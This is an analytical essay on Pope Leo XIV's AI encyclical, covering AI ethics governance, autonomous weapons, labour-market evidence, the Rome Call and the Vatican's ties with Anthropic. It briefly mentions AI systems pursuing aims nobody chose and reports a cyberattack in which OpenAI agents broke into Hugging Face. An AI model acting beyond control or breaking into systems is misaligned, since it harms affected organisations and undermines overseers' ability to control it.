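AI companies would say they already work on their systems' values through alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend and in keeping with human values. Leo doesn't object to alignment, but in paragraph 107 he says it is not enough. People must also be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to "shared standards of social justice". In his view, making AI more moral does not solve the problem if a handful of people decide what counts as moral.

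Suppose a company's chatbot always followed the values in its instructions. Millions of people might ask it whether to move a parent into a care home, or what their country owes to refugees. A small group of employees would have shaped all the answers, perhaps thoughtfully, but most of the people asking would have had no say in what the group decided and wouldn't know what it was.

Risse agrees with Leo here and shows that governments can cause the same problem. He criticises the Trump administration's executive order against "woke AI" for using the language of neutrality to impose its own ideology. Leo made a similar point in August 2026, when he told Catholic legislators that oversight should keep any single ideology or interest from dictating the values in AI systems.

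A sceptic may find this odd coming from a pope, since popes and bishops decide Catholic moral teaching without putting it to a vote. But Leo isn't asking for the Church to write chatbots' values. At the launch he said that the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace the experts. A more serious difficulty is that open discussion can end in a bad decision. Leo believes that some moral truths hold whatever the majority thinks, so he can't accept just any morality that public debate produces. He presumably appeals to shared standards of justice to deal with this, but people who disagree about assisted dying or borders often disagree about justice too.

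Paragraph 107 also assumes that somebody can determine an AI system's morality. Much alignment research examines the possibility that nobody can do so reliably, and that a system might therefore pursue aims that neither the company nor the public chose. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticizes Leo for ignoring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. *Antiqua et Nova* had discussed both the year before. The omission weakens the letter, because the question of who controls AI matters less if nobody can control it.

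### What it means to disarm AI

Leo's word for the remedy is "disarm". The term has caused some confusion, and Vatican Observatory's *Encyclical Update* refers readers to paragraph 110, where Leo defines it. Disarming AI means freeing it from the mentality of "armed" competition, which he finds in business and in the contest over what people think as well as in the military. He describes companies and countries racing for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets as they try to dominate one another. He also wants to discredit "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He says explicitly that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology.

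When he presented the letter on 25 May, Leo said he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026). He compared AI with nuclear technology, which the Church has long thought needs moral judgement and public control. The comparison is a little misleading, because campaigners for nuclear disarmament want to get rid of the bombs, and Leo doesn't want to get rid of AI. He wants it to be more like nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone. He added that disarming "is not enough" and that "we must build".

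In paragraph 106 he calls for a slower pace, along with robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who don't abdicate their responsibility. A slower pace would depend on such laws, because a company that spends six months checking its loan software for bias may lose customers to a rival that didn't, so even a conscientious manager has a reason to hurry. Asking each company to be more patient won't change that. The rules would have to bind all companies, including across borders, because countries also fear falling behind one another.

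Several critics find all this too vague to guide lawmakers. A court, for example, would probably struggle to decide whether a company has an armed mentality. Transformer complains that Leo mentions new taxes and a wider sharing of wealth without specifics. A reader who commented on the article thinks Leo lectured on data and water consumption instead of demanding independent testing of every leading model before it goes on sale, and suggests that the head of an AI company would much prefer the lecture. Risse is friendlier, but he also finds that the letter has many principles but little detail about institutions. He wants to know which bodies would govern AI, what powers they would have, and who would hold them to account.

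Poletko replies that encyclicals are "moral compasses rather than policy papers", in which popes point out problems and leave the mechanisms to politicians. The more specific popes get, the more criticism they attract from left and right. This argument has some merit, since a detailed rule about AI could age badly. But Risse has a good counterexample in Leo XIII, who endorsed trade unions in *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. That was a concrete answer to the power of factory owners, and it is a large part of why people still talk about the encyclical.

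The objection is right about the word "disarm", which doesn't specify what a legislator should prohibit. It is much weaker against the passages on automated decisions, because lawyers know what an explanation and an appeal are. Leo has also become more specific since May. According to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, at a Vatican conference on 30 October 2026 he called for concrete international steps, with effective institutions and clear lines of responsibility. He still hasn't said what the institutions should be.

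### Poor countries and data colonialism

Leo thinks the imbalance of power is worst between countries. In paragraph 178 he describes a new colonialism that "no longer dominates only bodies, but appropriates data". One of his examples is health data from vulnerable populations. A foreign company might collect patient records from clinics in a poor country, use them to develop a diagnostic program, and sell it back at a price the clinics can't afford. As with a colonial mine, the raw material leaves the country and most of the profit stays abroad, though no soldiers are involved and the patients may have signed a form.

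The comparison with colonialism fits better as a point about dependence, because a country that supplies data but owns neither the programs nor the computers has to accept whatever terms the owners offer. The word is otherwise open to challenge. Colonial powers took land and labour by force and left less for the people who lived there, whereas clinics that supply data still have their records.

In his August *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026), Leo warned that poorer nations were coming to rely on wealthier ones for AI, and that innovation could become "another vehicle for ideological or economic colonialism". He described a subtler domination when algorithms determine who is seen, or when platforms shape public debate without being accountable to anyone. He said the legislators' task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide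 it wisely", and he urged them to protect privacy, shield users from exploitation and insist on transparency, with oversight at local, national and international levels. He also asked for policies that support families, where he thinks people learn "trust before calculation".

Some critics who share Leo's concern for poor countries think his remedies would hurt those countries. The Senegalese entrepreneur Magatte Wade, in *The Pope Is Right About AI*, argues that rules requiring permission in advance favour whoever can afford lawyers and lobbyists. A large company can absorb the cost, but the same rule may stop a small team in Dakar from launching. She also argues that an international regulator would conflict with Leo's own principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions should be made close to the people they affect, because it would be too far from places like a rural school in Senegal.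 She adds that his warning about morality determined by a few applies equally to regulators and diplomats.

For many poor communities, Wade says, the immediate problem is getting access to AI at all. She cites World Bank figures that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that low-income countries account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use. Delay also harms people, such as a patient whose nurse could have checked symptoms with an AI program while the doctor was on the way. In Arab News' *AI is no match for the marvels of humanity*, the economist Michael Strain similarly wishes that Leo had said more about what AI could do for health and education in the developing world. He also thinks Leo trusts governments too much, and expects industrial policies to concentrate wealth and power further.

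Social Europe's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* argues instead that Leo asked for too little. On this view, four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top, and there is little reason to expect a different result from more powerful automation controlled by a more concentrated industry. Faster adoption would not by itself help the poor, because the effect depends on whether the technology assists workers or replaces them. Lushombo (2026), who spoke at the Vatican launch, warned that AI is making developing countries more vulnerable, but also thought that people in the global South could use it to gain a voice they haven't had before.

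Wade and Leo disagree less than her title for the dispute, protection against control, suggests. She wants people to get an explanation and a way to appeal when an automated system denies them credit, work or public services. She also wants companies to be liable for serious harm they knowingly cause, and strict legal limits on autonomous lethal force. She rejects a general system of prior approval, but Leo never clearly asks for one. Her objection would be decisive against a rule that made a teacher in Senegal wait for a committee in Geneva before using a translation program, but it has little force against checks on a system that decides who gets a loan, because a bad one hurts poor applicants first. A slower pace would be easier to defend if Leo had said which uses should slow down.

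### AI in war

In paragraphs 197 to 200 he discusses literal weapons, above all lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. He fears that AI will speed up war, make it more impersonal and lower "the threshold for resorting to violence". A government may be more willing to start shooting if it risks no soldiers of its own, and an officer who sees only entries on a screen may find it easier to continue.

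In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Love (2026) sets out the requirements in paragraph 200. Maryann Cusimano Love is a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, so she is a sympathetic reader.

- People must be accountable. Investigators must be able to trace a decision to use force back to human beings, and nobody may shift the blame onto "the machine".
- Human control over the use of force must be "effective, self-aware and responsible".
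- Countries must agree on a shared international framework to curb the arms race in AI.

Suppose software proposes 90 targets an hour and an officer approves each with a click. The officer makes every decision but has only 40 seconds for each, too little time to check whether the target is a barracks or a school. An army could call this human control, but it would not be "effective" control by Leo's standard.

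This still leaves room for some military uses of AI. Leo criticised just war theory so sharply that some outlets reported he had overturned it, but Love points out that he keeps a narrow exception for self-defence. A country under attack could presumably use AI to plan supply routes or detect incoming missiles. Shooting the missiles down is a harder case, because ships already carry guns that can fire at them automatically when a sailor would be too slow. A ban on machines that choose to kill people could allow such defences, although a system that shoots at aircraft may kill a pilot.

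Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and so might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. If they are right, Leo would have to say that human control is worth some additional deaths, which is an uncomfortable position. He could reply that autonomous weapons might make wars easier to start, and so could kill more people overall even if each strike were more accurate. Nobody has enough evidence to settle this, but the risk gives governments a reason to agree on limits before the weapons are widespread.

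The Holy See has pressed for such an agreement for years, and a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave it an opportunity. In August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines pick out and attack people on their own. They urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty at the conference. On 30 October Leo encouraged governments to move towards a ban, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. He said that a reliable system serving people was worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody could foresee or control. The Holy See then submitted a position paper on autonomous weapons in Geneva, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy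 See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 2 December Leo urged Nobel peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace", as Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* reported.

A treaty would be harder to police than the nuclear agreements Leo has in mind. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but the difference between a drone that waits for a human order and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which an army could change after an inspection. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states used in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before the weapons spread. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a ban.

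## What does the Vatican fear AI will do to work?

Far more people will encounter AI at work than on a battlefield, and Catholic social teaching began with the subject of work. Leo XIV's warnings about automation in *Magnifica Humanitas* extend an argument that Leo XIII made about factories.

### What Leo XIII said in 1891

In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII wrote that workers had lost their old guilds and gained nothing to replace them, which left them "isolated and helpless" before their employers. He said a small number of very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself".

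Leo XIII argued that a wage must be enough to support a worker who lives frugally, even if the worker has agreed to less. Employers at the time defended low pay by saying that they did no injustice as long as they paid the agreed wage. He replied that labour is personal, because a man's strength belongs to him, and if that were all, he could sell it for as little as he liked. But labour is also necessary, because the poor have no other way to stay alive. Someone who accepts a terrible wage to avoid hunger has hardly agreed freely, and Leo XIII called him a victim of "force and injustice".

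He thought workers' associations were the best protection and wanted more of them. He argued that people have a natural right to form such groups, so a state may not ban them altogether. But he disliked strikes and wanted governments to remove their causes, and he preferred that boards and associations, rather than the state, settle questions such as working hours.

Leo XIII also rejected socialism. He argued that a worker who saves his wages and buys a field has only turned them into land, so abolishing private property would rob him too. Leo wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners. Parts of the letter have aged badly, including the claim that women are naturally suited to work at home, but its argument about wages is still a good answer to the view that consent makes every bargain fair.

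In *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, Leo XIV (2025) said he chose his name for several reasons, but mainly because of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. His comparison of AI with the industrial revolution is limited because Leo XIII was writing about employers who needed workers and underpaid them, whereas many people now fear that employers will stop needing workers.

### Why a wage is not enough

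Leo XIV treats work as part of human dignity and not only as a source of income (paragraphs 148, 149 and 154). John Paul II had developed the idea in his 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, where he argued that the value of work comes first from the person doing it and only then from what it produces. Through work, people learn what they are capable of, support their families and contribute something others need.

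This seems to conflict with the teaching that dignity comes simply from existing. If a newborn and a dying man have full dignity, it can't come from a job. The claims are compatible if Leo means social and existential dignity, which unemployment can damage without affecting ontological dignity.

For Leo, therefore, income support cannot be the whole answer to unemployment. If the state paid the dismissed warehouse worker her old wage for the rest of her life, she could keep her flat, and that matters a lot. But the payments would not replace her colleagues or the chance to get better at something.

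Leo is not arguing against unemployment benefits, and popes have been more flexible about cash payments than this principle suggests. Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, that financial help for the poor should be provisional and that the larger aim should be a dignified life through work. Five years later, during the pandemic, he suggested that it might be time to consider a universal basic wage. He was writing to groups representing people such as street vendors, who already worked hard but had no secure income.

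### The harms Leo expects

Some of the harms Leo describes, including deskilling and surveillance in paragraph 150, would fall on people who keep their jobs. An experienced warehouse worker knows where everything is and which shelves jam. If a headset directs her every step, she no longer needs that knowledge, and the company can replace her with a new hire. The same headset can record each pause. She may keep her job and her wage, but she has less say over how she works and less power to ask for a raise. Employment figures don't measure these harms, so good figures wouldn't show that Leo is wrong about them.

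Paragraphs 151 to 153 are about losing work altogether and a split between a few very well-paid people and everyone else. Paragraph 167 adds insecurity among the young. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job, or gets only short contracts, has trouble renting a flat or starting a family, and misses the years when people usually learn a trade.

In paragraph 173, Leo discusses workers whom most users of AI never see. Data labellers mark up examples for a system to learn from, for instance by drawing boxes around pedestrians in thousands of street photographs. Content moderators look at violent or abusive material so that other people won't have to. Miners dig up the metals used in the hardware. AI creates or sustains these jobs, so Leo's concern about them would remain even if automation never put anybody out of work.

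### What the employment figures show so far

The United States, where researchers have studied the question closely, does not have mass unemployment. Gould reports in *A weakening labor market* that the unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but it fell partly because people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and job growth averaged only 47,000 a month over three months. The job market is weak, but these totals don't show how much of that is due to AI.

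Companies often cite AI when they announce job cuts. According to Yam News, a Taiwanese news site, US employers announced 617,189 cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, about a fifth. In all of 2025 they had attributed 54,836 to AI. But in October 2026 they attributed only 1,265, the lowest monthly figure of the year. These attributions may not be fully reliable, since a chief executive may prefer to tell investors about AI than about disappointing sales.

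Workers report much less disruption. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 per cent had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, found the result surprising. A Yale Budget Lab analysis in October found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

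But a question about lost jobs will miss people who never got a first job. The best-known evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, to compare jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks with jobs in which it can't, looking at each age group separately.

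In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment for people of the same age in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than firing them, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

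The economists say they can't yet determine how much of the gap AI caused. The gap persists when they exclude technology companies, and when they account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before AI was in wide use. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly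 in 2026 either.

The two findings can both be right. A graduate who wanted to write software but now serves coffee counts as employed in the household survey, but not in the exposed occupation that the Stanford economists tracked. If this is common, AI is changing which jobs young people get more than whether they have one. A small effect could also be hard to detect in a survey that reaches a limited number of recent graduates.

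There are similar signs elsewhere. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more sharply since the end of 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Firms were also ending fewer contracts, and those that used AI intensively had not cut total employment relative to other firms. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) describe a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which estimated that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall.

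The evidence fits paragraph 167, on the young, much better than it fits a prediction of general job loss, but it doesn't refute that prediction. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and most of that time is still to come. AI systems have improved so much in the past year that employment figures from 2026 may be a poor guide to employment in 2030.

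### Labour's share of income

Leo also fears that the gains will go to a few. Economists often study this through labour's share, the part of national income that people earn by working, as opposed to profits, rents and other income from owning things. In the United States it is at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. By a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since 1929.

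AI may be worsening the decline in workers' share of income, but it can't be the main cause, because most of the decline happened long before chatbots could write reports. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, traces workers' share of business income from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to between 54 and 57 per cent in most years since 2010. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was two decades before such chatbots existed.

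Labour's share of income is also an imperfect test of what Leo says about a well-paid few. An AI researcher's salary of millions counts as labour income, just like a cleaner's wage, so the share could stay level while the gap between the two grew enormously. The share does measure how much of the economy's income goes to company owners rather than workers, which also worries him.

Barr thinks the outcome depends heavily on competition. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he describes one future in which AI becomes cheap and available everywhere and small businesses benefit, and another in which a handful of companies and their investors take most of the gains. He says nobody knows how widely the benefits will be shared. Leo has the second future in mind when he objects to the power of a few technology companies.

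### What Leo wants employers and governments to do

Leo doesn't ask anyone to ban automation. He suggests several things that could make it less harmful:

- Whenever a company introduces automation, there should be measures to protect jobs and retrain staff (paragraph 156).
- People should be able to contest what an algorithm decides about them when they apply for work, much like the borrower whom a bank's software turns down.
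- Governments should use taxes to share out the gains (paragraphs 162 and 164).
- Unions should have a renewed role (paragraph 155).

The first of these fits the usual account of automation, in which machines replace workers, better than it fits what economists are finding. If companies are quietly hiring fewer young people, they never reach a point where they must offer retraining, and the people who lose out aren't yet on the staff. Strong protection for existing workers could even make it harder for young people to find work, because an employer who expects dismissals to be expensive may hesitate to hire. Such a rule would help a fifty-year-old warehouse worker but might do nothing for her daughter who has just left school.

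The right to contest a decision has the same gap. An applicant can ask why a program rejected her, and she should get a real answer, but she has nothing to appeal if the company never advertised the job. To help her, a government would need policies aimed at hiring, such as subsidies for apprenticeships. Employers have good reason to want this too. The Stanford economists found that employment had risen among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If beginners can't get that practice, there will be fewer experienced people to hire in twenty years.

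Unions look more promising against deskilling and surveillance. The warehouse staff know that parcels per hour is a bad measure when somebody is training a new colleague, and they could negotiate over what the program counts and who sees the results. This also fits Leo's principle of subsidiarity, since the people affected would help make the rules. Unions could probably do less for data labellers, who may work for contractors far from the company that uses their labels.

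The two Leos differ somewhat on taxes. Leo XIII thought a state would be "unjust and cruel" if it taxed private owners more than was fair, and he hoped to narrow the gap between rich and poor by spreading ownership. That idea deserves more attention, because if ordinary workers owned a large part of the companies that profit from AI, a fall in labour's share of income would matter less to them. Some of their lost wages would return as dividends. But people who are short of rent can't save up for shares, so spreading ownership would probably still need help from the tax system.

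Cash payments would relieve poverty, but Leo has said that income is not enough. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, has a proposal that fits Leo's view fairly well. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash compensation, and to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better wages and conditions when employers have to compete for them. The plan would be expensive. Jobs invented only to keep people busy would do little for workers' dignity, but caring for the old is plainly not that kind of job.

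### Won't automation create new jobs?

The usual objection to these worries is that people have heard them before. Machines replaced weavers and typists, yet most people who want a job today have one, often in occupations that didn't exist in their great-grandparents' time. In IANS's *US* (2026), Barr says there is significant evidence that AI is making some workers more productive, "increasing demand in some sectors, and even creating new occupations". In Dixon's survey, more people had found a new kind of job through AI than had lost a job to it.

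A Catholic can accept nearly all of that, but the new-jobs argument is about totals and leaves open who suffers during the adjustment, which can take a long time. Industrialisation had been under way for generations when Leo XIII found, in *Rerum Novarum*, that most workers were still in misery. Their descendants were much better off, but that did not help the people who were hungry in 1891, and the Church's idea of the common good doesn't allow anyone to disregard them.

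The quality of the new jobs matters as well. Dixon's survey gave data labelling as one example of work that AI had created, but it is also among the jobs that worry Leo in paragraph 173. An economist can reasonably count these jobs as a gain in employment, but their effect on workers' dignity depends on the pay, the hours and how employers treat people.

These replies are good reasons to help people through the change, but they don't show that it will be worse than earlier ones. The best argument that it will be worse is based on the range of work AI could learn. A loom could weave but couldn't keep accounts, so displaced weavers or their children could move into other work. A system that can learn most kinds of office work might learn the new jobs too, perhaps before people have retrained for them, though nobody knows yet how far that will go.

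### Could people live well without paid work?

Others accept that jobs may disappear and think this could be wonderful. If machines produced plenty and governments shared it fairly, people could raise their children, play music and look after their neighbours without having to work for an employer. Many retired people already live like this and don't think they lack dignity.

*Rerum Novarum* supports this view more than one might expect. Leo XIII wrote that even in Eden people would have worked, but as their "free choice" and "delight", and that work became compulsory only after sin. He also insisted on rest, including a Sunday free for worship, because he did not think life was ultimately about work. His case for a just wage depended on the fact that the poor must work to live. If they had a secure income from elsewhere, they could turn down a bad job, and the injustice that troubled him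 most would be much rarer.

A Catholic might naturally reply that work means more than employment. A father who stays at home with a disabled son is working even if nobody pays him, so the Church can welcome a future with fewer paid hours as long as people still have something worthwhile to do for one another. That seems right to me, but it is a large concession. If unpaid work is enough for dignity, income support combined with useful unpaid activity might be an adequate answer to unemployment after all.

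Leo's position is stronger on what jobs provide that hobbies often don't. A job gives people a reason to get up and brings them together with people they didn't choose. Many unemployed people are unhappy even when they have enough to live on. This is imperfect evidence, because most of their neighbours work, and they might feel quite different if nobody did. A society could also share out the remaining work, so that everyone had a three-day week instead of half the population having no job. That would keep most of what Leo values about work and give people more of the rest that Leo XIII wanted for them.

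The harder problem is that workers could lose their bargaining power. Leo XIII wrote in *Rerum Novarum* that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". Unions depend on employers needing workers, since a strike works only if it stops production. If AI let the owners of capital manage without most workers, those workers would have nothing to withhold, and their income would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines or the government. They could still vote, but they would have lost the form of pressure that *Rerum Novarum* relied on.

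In a Catholic Stand essay on the encyclical's "missing theology of labor", one Catholic critic argues that Leo XIV has not faced this. The critic praises other parts of the letter but complains that its treatment of work falls back on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the years of *Rerum Novarum* and *Laborem Exercens*. The complaint is a little unfair about the present, when most employers still need their staff and older ideas such as fair pay and unions still matter. But it is a serious complaint about a future in which employers don't need staff. Fair pay doesn't help people no employer wants to hire, and a union of such people could not strike, so it would need another way to be heard.

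## How have AI companies and governments responded to the Vatican?

The Vatican can't tax an AI company or ban a product, so getting what it wants for workers and borrowers depends on persuading people who can. Its efforts began around 2016, when Church officials and technology executives started a series of conversations in Rome called the Minerva Dialogues. Participants included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026). Several large companies have since signed a Vatican pledge, and a co-founder of another spoke at the launch of the encyclical. It is much harder to show that any of these companies has built anything differently as a result.

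### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The pledge dates from 28 February 2020 and came from the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank. In the Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), the sponsors express "their desire to work together" to promote six principles:

- Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
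- Responsibility: people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: nobody should create biased systems or act on their bias.
- Reliability: the systems must work dependably.
- Security and privacy: they must work securely and respect users' privacy.

In other, more specific passages, the sponsors say people should know when they are dealing with a machine. They also suggest a "duty of explanation", which would give people information about the logic behind an algorithm's decision, and they want new regulation for riskier technologies such as facial recognition. Six years later, Leo asked for similar protections for people denied a loan or a job by software.

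The first to sign were the academy itself, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry, as the University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* records. Support then spread to other religions, universities and companies:

- January 2023: Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah attended a Rome Call meeting at the Vatican with the first signatories. Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call"*, thanked the organisers for promoting "a shared ethics".
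- May 2024: Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury and the most senior Anglican bishop, endorsed the pledge, as Vatican News (2024) reported.
- July 2024: sixteen leaders from most of the world's major religions gathered in Hiroshima to sign, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). Cisco had joined by then. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who teaches the ethics of technology, presented an addendum on generative AI.
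- October 2025: the software company Salesforce signed. The RenAIssance Foundation, which promotes the pledge, also lists the chipmaker Qualcomm.
- January 2026: the Roya Institute (2026), which works on human rights and discrimination, joined.

The text contains no reporting requirement, no penalty and no provision for anyone to check whether signatories keep to it. Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation in 2021, and its report on 2022 and 2023 describes its mission as promoting signatures, discussion and a sense of shared responsibility (RenAIssance Foundation, 2024). Suppose a signatory made the software that refused the dismissed warehouse worker a loan, and nobody could explain the refusal. That would seem to break the first principle, although the company might cite the words "in principle" in its defence. In either case, the pledge provides no complaints process for the worker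 to use.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) says the Rome Call has become a "gold standard" of AI practice. A long list of signatures is not evidence of what the signatories do, though the description may be true of the Call's reputation. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) records that the academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, stressed "translating ethics into practice" when the company signed. A public promise still has some use, because employees and journalists can quote it when a company breaks it.

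### Sharing a stage with Anthropic

Anthropic had not signed the Rome Call when the Vatican invited its co-founder Christopher Olah, an atheist, to the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). Olah sat among the cardinals and theologians beside him.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah began by acknowledging that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He mentioned commercial survival, the race to stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. Since good intentions don't remove these pressures, he wanted outside critics who would "tell the labs when we are failing".

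He then named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed. The first was how to share the gains with the rest of the world if AI displaces labour on a very large scale. He said those gains will arise in a few rich countries and nobody has a mechanism for sharing them. The second was what it would mean for people and families to flourish when AI is everywhere. The third was about the nature of the models, where his team's findings had left him less sure than Leo.

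The Vatican gave little public explanation for the invitation. An unnamed senior official told the National Catholic Reporter that it showed a desire to take a fuller part in discussions about AI, and said, "We haven't usually invited someone from the outside." Personal contacts probably helped. Olah had been looking for Catholic voices, and in October 2025 a colleague put him in touch with Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America. Meetings at Anthropic followed, and about 15 Christian leaders spent time with the people who build its AI model, Claude. Religion News Service reports that some of them proposed giving Claude something like confession, in which it could receive forgiveness. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, explained that a model trained on the internet might not learn that forgiveness is possible.

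Many Catholics also admired Anthropic for refusing to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and fourteen Catholic scholars supported it in court. But Green, one of the scholars, told the National Catholic Reporter (2026) that Anthropic hasn't ruled out autonomous weapons entirely, and that its objection is that today's technology is too unreliable. Leo would object to the weapons even if they became reliable.

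### The charge of "pope-washing"

Before the launch, critics complained that the Vatican was endorsing Anthropic, a powerful company. Some called it "pope-washing", meaning that a company appears beside religious leaders so that customers overlook its faults. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it used pirated books, and it had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies.

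Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, credited Anthropic with doing things its competitors don't. But he worried that Olah's appearance might endorse the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable "so long as we can understand what it's thinking", when nobody yet knows how to control such a system. Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame who chairs Meta's oversight board, said the partnership made him "nervous". He had no doubt that AI companies would love to co-opt religious communities. Green thinks the people at Anthropic are honest, but he remembers that the ethics materials he worked on with Google and other companies in 2018 didn't always make a difference.

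Several people defended the Vatican. Andrea Ciucci, the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people who create technology must take responsibility for it, "so we need to talk to them". Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley who had joined the meetings at Anthropic, said it would be "morally reprehensible" to refuse a partnership the industry had asked for. Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in Church meetings with AI developers, warned against reading the invitation as an endorsement of the company.

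Ciucci and McGuire give good reasons for talking to AI companies, but the Vatican could do that without sharing a stage with them at the launch of an encyclical. Camosy defended the publicity itself because he thought Olah's presence would give the letter credibility in Silicon Valley. If so, both sides gained from the event, and the critics were right that it offered moral credit.

The Vatican's best evidence that it made no concessions is the letter itself, in which Leo objects at length to the power of a few technology companies. But a company that presents itself as the responsible member of its industry can be comfortable with criticism of the industry as a whole. The occasion also brought the Vatican close to one side in an American political fight. Anthropic had given $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI regulation, and David Sacks, President Trump's lead adviser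 on AI, had accused the company of spreading fear to shape the rules to its advantage.

### "Hoax" and "fake news"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

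Trump answered on the Monday in a series of social media posts. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

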